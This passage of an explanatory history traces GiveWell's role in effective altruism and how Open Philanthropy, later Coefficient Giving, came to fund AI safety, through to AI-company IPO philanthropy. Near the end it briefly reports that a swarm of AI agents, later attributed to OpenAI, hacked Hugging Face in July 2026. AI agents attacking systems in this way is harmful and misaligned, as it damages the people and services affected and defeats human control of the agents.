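Karnofsky thought most people would find this strange. While GiveWell and Good Ventures were exploring causes, people most often advised them to choose something they were passionate about. The columnist David Brooks had warned that people who take a job only to give away the salary may come to love humanity in general but not the people around them. Karnofsky replied that effective altruism is itself a passion.

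He also contrasted GiveWell with some other groups in the movement that put great effort into philosophical questions, such as whether enabling a birth is as valuable as averting a death. GiveWell accepted that the answers could matter enormously, but it doubted that more study would settle these questions and preferred ones on which research could make progress.

One reader objected that this approach favours whatever is easy to measure. Malnutrition might kill more people than malaria, he wrote, yet GiveWell recommended no nutrition charities because it lacked evidence about them. Karnofsky agreed that GiveWell had concentrated on measurable, short-term results, and said it was trying to change this through GiveWell Labs. That month, Giving What We Can began publishing a three-part conversation with Karnofsky on its blog.

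By March 2022, GiveWell was more guarded. In a paper for its board, GiveWell (2022) noted the growing attention to effective altruism and set aside half an hour to discuss the "opportunities and risks" this created for GiveWell. The movement, which had needed GiveWell's support when it was new, was now large enough to affect GiveWell's reputation.

### How people found GiveWell and the movement

The best early evidence of who sent donors to GiveWell is a survey in its metrics report for 2011. Of 385 donors, 26% had come through Singer, 6% through LessWrong (an online forum about rational thinking) and 2% through Giving What We Can.

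According to GiveWell, donors of $10,000 or more had most commonly found it while looking for help with giving better, and the rest were most likely to have heard of it from people like Singer or from the press. The pattern was similar in 2012, when GiveWell listed online searches, links from other sites and Singer as the most common ways of finding it.

A survey like this counts people, so it is a poor measure of how much money each route brought in. Giving What We Can had only 180 members at the end of 2011, too few to have supplied many donors, but each had promised a tenth of their income. The answers also depend on memory, and someone who read Singer in 2009 and searched for charities in 2011 could truthfully name either as their route.

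The survey also covers only how people came to GiveWell, not how GiveWell led people to effective altruism. The movement's surveys of its own members cover the latter. In 2014, 39 of 813 people had first heard of effective altruism through GiveWell, compared with 255 through LessWrong and 82 through Giving What We Can. But Moss reports in *EA Survey 2019 Series* that 42.7% of respondents called GiveWell important in getting them involved, second only to 80,000 Hours at 47.8%. GiveWell seems to have introduced few people to the movement but helped to convince many who had already heard of it.

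Singer's influence is harder to isolate because it runs through books, talks and university courses. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* suggests that he "should probably be his own category".

*EA Survey 2022* found that newcomers had become less likely to first hear of effective altruism through GiveWell, Giving What We Can or LessWrong. Of respondents, 22.6% had first heard of it from someone they knew, 13.5% from 80,000 Hours and 13.1% from a book, article or blog post. In 2024 just over half of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through outreach, such as an advertisement or a book by someone in the movement.

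### Several roots, or a public face?

Early participants in the movement usually describe several groups that grew together. In *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, Anthis (2022) names four that converged between 2008 and 2012: GiveWell, the Oxford organisations, Felicifia, and the LessWrong community, which had close ties to an institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Anthis adds that many other people came through Singer's books or the economists who test aid programmes with randomised trials.

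Individual histories support this picture. In *a personal history of involvement with effective altruism*, a GiveWell volunteer describes starting to read LessWrong in 2010 because its essays on utilitarianism made sense to someone who already followed GiveWell. But some of the groups were more closely connected than others. Ord and MacAskill both used the Felicifia forum, though Anthis, who joined it as a teenager, may overstate its importance. The Oxford group built most of the movement's lasting institutions, while GiveWell spent its time evaluating charities and did less to bring people together.

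Gleiberman, a development researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues instead that from the beginning the movement presented Singer's argument and GiveWell's charities to the public, while an inner core was concerned with future technology and existential risk (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). She spent four years observing the movement online and analysed 4,836 documents.

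Her best evidence concerns Oxford. By 2004, Ord was writing with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to develop the idea of existential risk. Ord was working at Bostrom's institute when he conceived Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped design its first logo. Around 2011, Beckstead was speaking to reporters about global poverty while writing a doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that new members tended to start with an interest in poverty or animals, and that the case for reducing existential risk often convinced them later. The Centre for Effective Altruism eventually drew this path as a funnel, with a wide audience at the top and a small, committed core at the bottom.

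Much of this evidence has an innocent explanation. Beckstead could care about both subjects, and reporters were asking him about a society that fought poverty. In a survey, people who changed their minds after hearing an argument look the same as people who were led along in stages. One member Gleiberman quotes took several years to come round to existential risk and "never felt duped or bait-and-switched". The aim of doing the most good can justify either bednets or AI research, depending on a person's other beliefs, so the ambiguity need not be a tactic. The documents were also public. Gleiberman acknowledges this in calling the agenda "hidden in plain sight", and she doesn't doubt that the people involved were sincere.

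One of her quotations is harder to dismiss. Jonas Vollmer, who helped to run a fundraising group in the movement, wrote in 2018 that the group prioritised the long-term future but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". So at least one organisation knowingly raised money for poverty charities while giving priority to another cause.

Little of Gleiberman's account applies to the finance workers who started GiveWell as a donor club, but it better explains what happened afterwards. Once GiveWell had a reputation for careful evidence, other people could use its charities, whether or not GiveWell wanted them to, to introduce effective altruism, even as the movement's leaders increasingly cared about other causes.

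## How did GiveWell's work lead to money for AI safety?

By mid-2010, some of GiveWell's followers were asking whether to donate to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a charity close to LessWrong that worked on the dangers of artificial intelligence. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky replied that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. But he did not think the Institute was a good place to donate.

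Paul Crowley, a reader, asked how any charity for people alive today could compete with one that made human extinction even slightly less likely. Karnofsky answered that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures, but he had no figures he could trust for the Institute. He compared giving on that basis to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an enormous reward. Nick Beckstead objected that people can be confident a risk exceeds one in a million without knowing its exact size, and that ignoring the risk is also a choice.

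### GiveWell Labs and Good Ventures

Before 2011, GiveWell knew only one person who seemed likely to give $1 million or more in the near future. In 2011 it met several, including Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who planned to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes. In its review of the year, GiveWell wrote that these contacts made research for major donors more feasible and more important.

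GiveWell Labs opened on 8 September 2011. Karnofsky wrote in *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (2011) that it would consider any kind of project in any field, use about a quarter of GiveWell's research time, and start with at least $1 million that donors had promised. Until then, GiveWell had chosen charities without knowing how much its readers would give, so it needed charities that could use almost any amount. Because GiveWell Labs knew how much it had to give, it could fund a single project.

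Tuna had joined GiveWell's board that April. In December, Good Ventures gave $500,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation and $250,000 to a deworming charity, as Tuna announced in *Guest post from Cari Tuna*. After a year of talking to other philanthropists, she concluded that GiveWell came closest to her values. In June 2012 the two organisations said they would "act as a single team" where their interests overlapped (Karnofsky, 2012, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*), but each kept control of its own money.

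In a paper for its board that August, GiveWell (2012) denied that a rich donor had pulled it away from proven charities. It had considered funding individual projects as early as February 2011, and it doubted that it could find enough outstanding opportunities if it kept insisting on proof. That doubt fits the shortage of good charities GiveWell had reported in 2010. But without Good Ventures, GiveWell would have had little money to spend on unproven ideas.

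### A different way of choosing

In August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. The new name was partly meant to separate it from GiveWell, because the work was becoming "something extremely different", as Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*.

GiveWell looked for programmes with strong evidence. Open Philanthropy first looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable, meaning that the problem was large, few others were working on it, and more money could help. It then relied heavily on its staff's judgement to find grants within those causes, and was willing for many to fail as long as a few succeeded on a large scale. It calls this "hits-based giving".

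In the earlier example, Charity B averts one death for every $2,500, so $1 million would avert 400 deaths if B could use it all. Suppose a research project costs $1 million and has a 2% chance of averting 50,000 deaths, but otherwise achieves nothing. On average it averts 1,000 deaths, so it looks better than B even though it will probably fail. But the 2% is a judgement, and if the real chance is 0.5%, the average falls to 250 and B is the better choice.

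By 2016 most staff worked almost entirely on either GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation on 1 June 2017. According to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy paid it $2.65 million for the project's assets, and 15 employees moved to the new organisation, including Karnofsky. Hassenfeld became GiveWell's sole executive director. Directors with an interest in both organisations did not vote on the sale. The two organisations stayed close, with Karnofsky and Tuna remaining on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld joining Open Philanthropy's.

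Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that Open Philanthropy's work was much more debatable than GiveWell's and that he did not want it to damage GiveWell's reputation. He also wanted people to be able to support either organisation without supporting the other.

### The case against the Singularity Institute

GiveWell had treated the Singularity Institute as outside its scope, but GiveWell Labs could consider any charity. In 2012, Karnofsky's LessWrong post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell still would not recommend it. The Institute thought someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It believed such a machine would reshape the world to suit its goals, so it wanted a theory of how to make those goals "Friendly" before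 anyone built one.

Karnofsky thought a machine built on such a theory would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the proof that it was safe, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment and a small mistake could be fatal.

Karnofsky also accused the Institute of overlooking a safer design, which he called a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that carries out its own plan. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it compares routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and he argued that people could then use a very intelligent tool to study how to make a safe agent.

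Finally, he thought the Institute's scenario was too specific, because other technology might change the world so much before AGI arrived that a theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky doubted the organisation as well as its ideas. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not clearly answered. Karnofsky still considered reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising cause, and it was already on GiveWell Labs' agenda.

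His prediction about tools has held up poorly. Companies now build AI agents, and in July 2026 a swarm of them hacked the software site Hugging Face, as Smith (2026) notes in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. AI safety researchers now run many experiments on existing models, so his demand for experiments has held up better.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

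Four years after the critique, Karnofsky (2016) described himself in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* as an advocate of work on AI risk. He had once assumed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying, perhaps including the difference between tools and agents. Then he got to know researchers in the field, saw how people received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so the experts' lack of worry was not reassuring.

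This removes an objection but doesn't show that the danger is large, because if nobody has the relevant expertise, nobody can confirm the worry either.

Karnofsky had also become less insistent on being able to try something, see the result and adjust. The history of philanthropy had persuaded him that people sometimes achieve a great deal through reasoning alone. And he had come to trust the effective altruism community more, partly because it had noticed AI risk early. He acknowledged that these changes in his thinking influenced one another, and he was not certain he was right.

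Open Philanthropy had already acted on his new view. In 2016 it made AI risk a priority, at first by committing senior staff time more than money. It was mainly concerned with "transformative AI", which Coefficient Giving's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* defines roughly as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

### The grants

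An early grant, in August 2015, went to the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* lists it as $1.2 million. In March 2017, while still part of GiveWell, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

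Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano. Both men worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The disclosure let outsiders take these ties into account, but they could not tell from it whether Open Philanthropy would have made the same grant without the ties. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Daniela is president. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025.

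Recent grants are far larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder expects the total to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy, is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

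Coefficient Giving now also decides quickly. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute. A typical grant needs approval from only the staff member who investigated it and one other person.

Coefficient Giving's reported totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million. For earlier years, Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* quotes a figure from a LessWrong analysis of about $336 million for AI safety since 2017. Adding the two figures would be misleading because their periods may overlap and their categories differ.

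Coefficient Giving's share of all AI safety funding is also uncertain. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, which compares funders, relies on the grants published by Coefficient Giving, but some of its grants are not public. AI companies and governments also fund their own safety research.

### What GiveWell contributed

GiveWell gave Tuna and Moskovitz a research team they trusted, housed it for almost six years, and supplied its leader, Karnofsky. When Open Philanthropy became independent, Karnofsky promised to keep up a habit it had taken from GiveWell, publishing the reasoning behind many of its grants along with his staff's reservations.

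Some of Karnofsky's critics came too. Beckstead later worked at Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser works on AI at Coefficient Giving.

While Open Philanthropy was part of GiveWell, Good Ventures funded most of its grants and running costs. GiveWell's own grant money did not pay for AI safety. Donors who supported GiveWell's operating costs may have paid for some of the early research, since GiveWell set aside a quarter of its research time for GiveWell Labs in 2011, but gifts for recommended charities went to those charities.

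### Did poverty charity draw people and money to AI?

Gleiberman argues that effective altruism used poverty as its public face. This suggests a more specific charge against GiveWell, that its reputation for careful work on malaria and worms attracted staff and donors whose work and money later went to AI.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, fits the first half of the charge. Smith reports that he came to the organisation to research global health and was somewhat sceptical of its interest in AI. He now leads one of the largest funders of AI safety. He defends the early AI grants by saying "it's a low probability, but a really big outcome", which is close to the reasoning Karnofsky distrusted in 2010. But Berger changed his mind publicly, over more than a decade. And the readers who asked about the Singularity Institute in 2010 were already interested in AI, so some of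 the influence went from readers to GiveWell.

The charge is weaker for the donors. By Karnofsky's account, Tuna and Moskovitz were already willing to consider any cause when they met GiveWell in 2011, before GiveWell Labs opened, so nobody had to use malaria nets to win their support first. Small donors could still choose to give only to GiveWell's charities.

Open Philanthropy's spending did shift toward AI safety, though. In 2018 about 5% of its grants addressed AI risk, according to a speaker in EA Global's *How sure are we about this AI stuff* (2018). In the LessWrong analysis, AI safety made up about 12% of giving since 2017. Berger's comparisons with the Gates Foundation imply that Coefficient Giving spent between $800 million and $1 billion in 2025, which would make AI safety's share roughly 35% to 44%. That share could be about half in 2026, since Coefficient Giving expected to give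 away $2 billion in total.

Defenders can reply that money for global health grew as well. The next table compares how much Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, provided for AI safety and for GiveWell's recommendations. It leaves out Open Philanthropy's other global health funding.

| Year | AI safety ($ million) | GiveWell's recommendations ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | no comparable figure | 300 |
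| 2024 | 168 | about 100 |
| 2025 | 351 | about 100 |
| 2026 | over 1,000 expected | 1,000 committed |

The reply is right about 2026, but between 2021 and 2025 Good Ventures' support for GiveWell's recommendations fell by two thirds, and in 2025 AI safety received more than three times as much as they did. Funding for the two has therefore not always grown together. The figures don't prove that spending on AI safety caused the cut, because Good Ventures might have reduced its support anyway.

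### AI wealth for malaria nets

Money may now begin to go from AI to global health. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026 it promised to donate any shares it receives from these investments directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

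The gift is partly meant to protect Coefficient Giving's independence. If it kept the shares, it would profit from companies affected by the AI policies it pays people to study. The charity expects no cash for some time and says the gift's value is uncertain.

Anthropic's IPO on 19 November 2026 raised hopes of much larger donations. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. One of them, Dario Amodei, was trying to bring effective donors together in 2010. But the pledge does not commit the founders to giving to GiveWell's charities.

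Separately, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might give to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose out to AI. Who would benefit was still undecided when Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) wrote *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Phil Buchanan, who heads a centre that studies philanthropy, told them the plan was hard to discuss because "it's all so abstract".

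The largest numbers are forecasts. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, it would come to roughly $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually. He had "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices.

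All these sums depend on share prices, so they could shrink even if everyone kept their promises. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KQED reported, 5% of Anthropic would be worth $75 billion. If the share price halved before the fund sold anything, that stake would be worth $37.5 billion.

A fall in AI share prices would hurt AI safety as well as global health. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, for example, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents had carried out. If AI shares collapsed, groups like Redwood could lose funding at the same time as malaria charities. Even after giving its own shares away, Coefficient Giving would still have an interest in high AI share prices, because it hopes to advise donors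 whose wealth comes from AI.

GiveWell is at risk even before any of this new wealth arrives, because the $4.5 billion committed to its recommendations for 2026–2028 is based partly on the expectation of more money to come, as Reid explains. If that money never comes, charities that have expanded may have to shrink after 2028.
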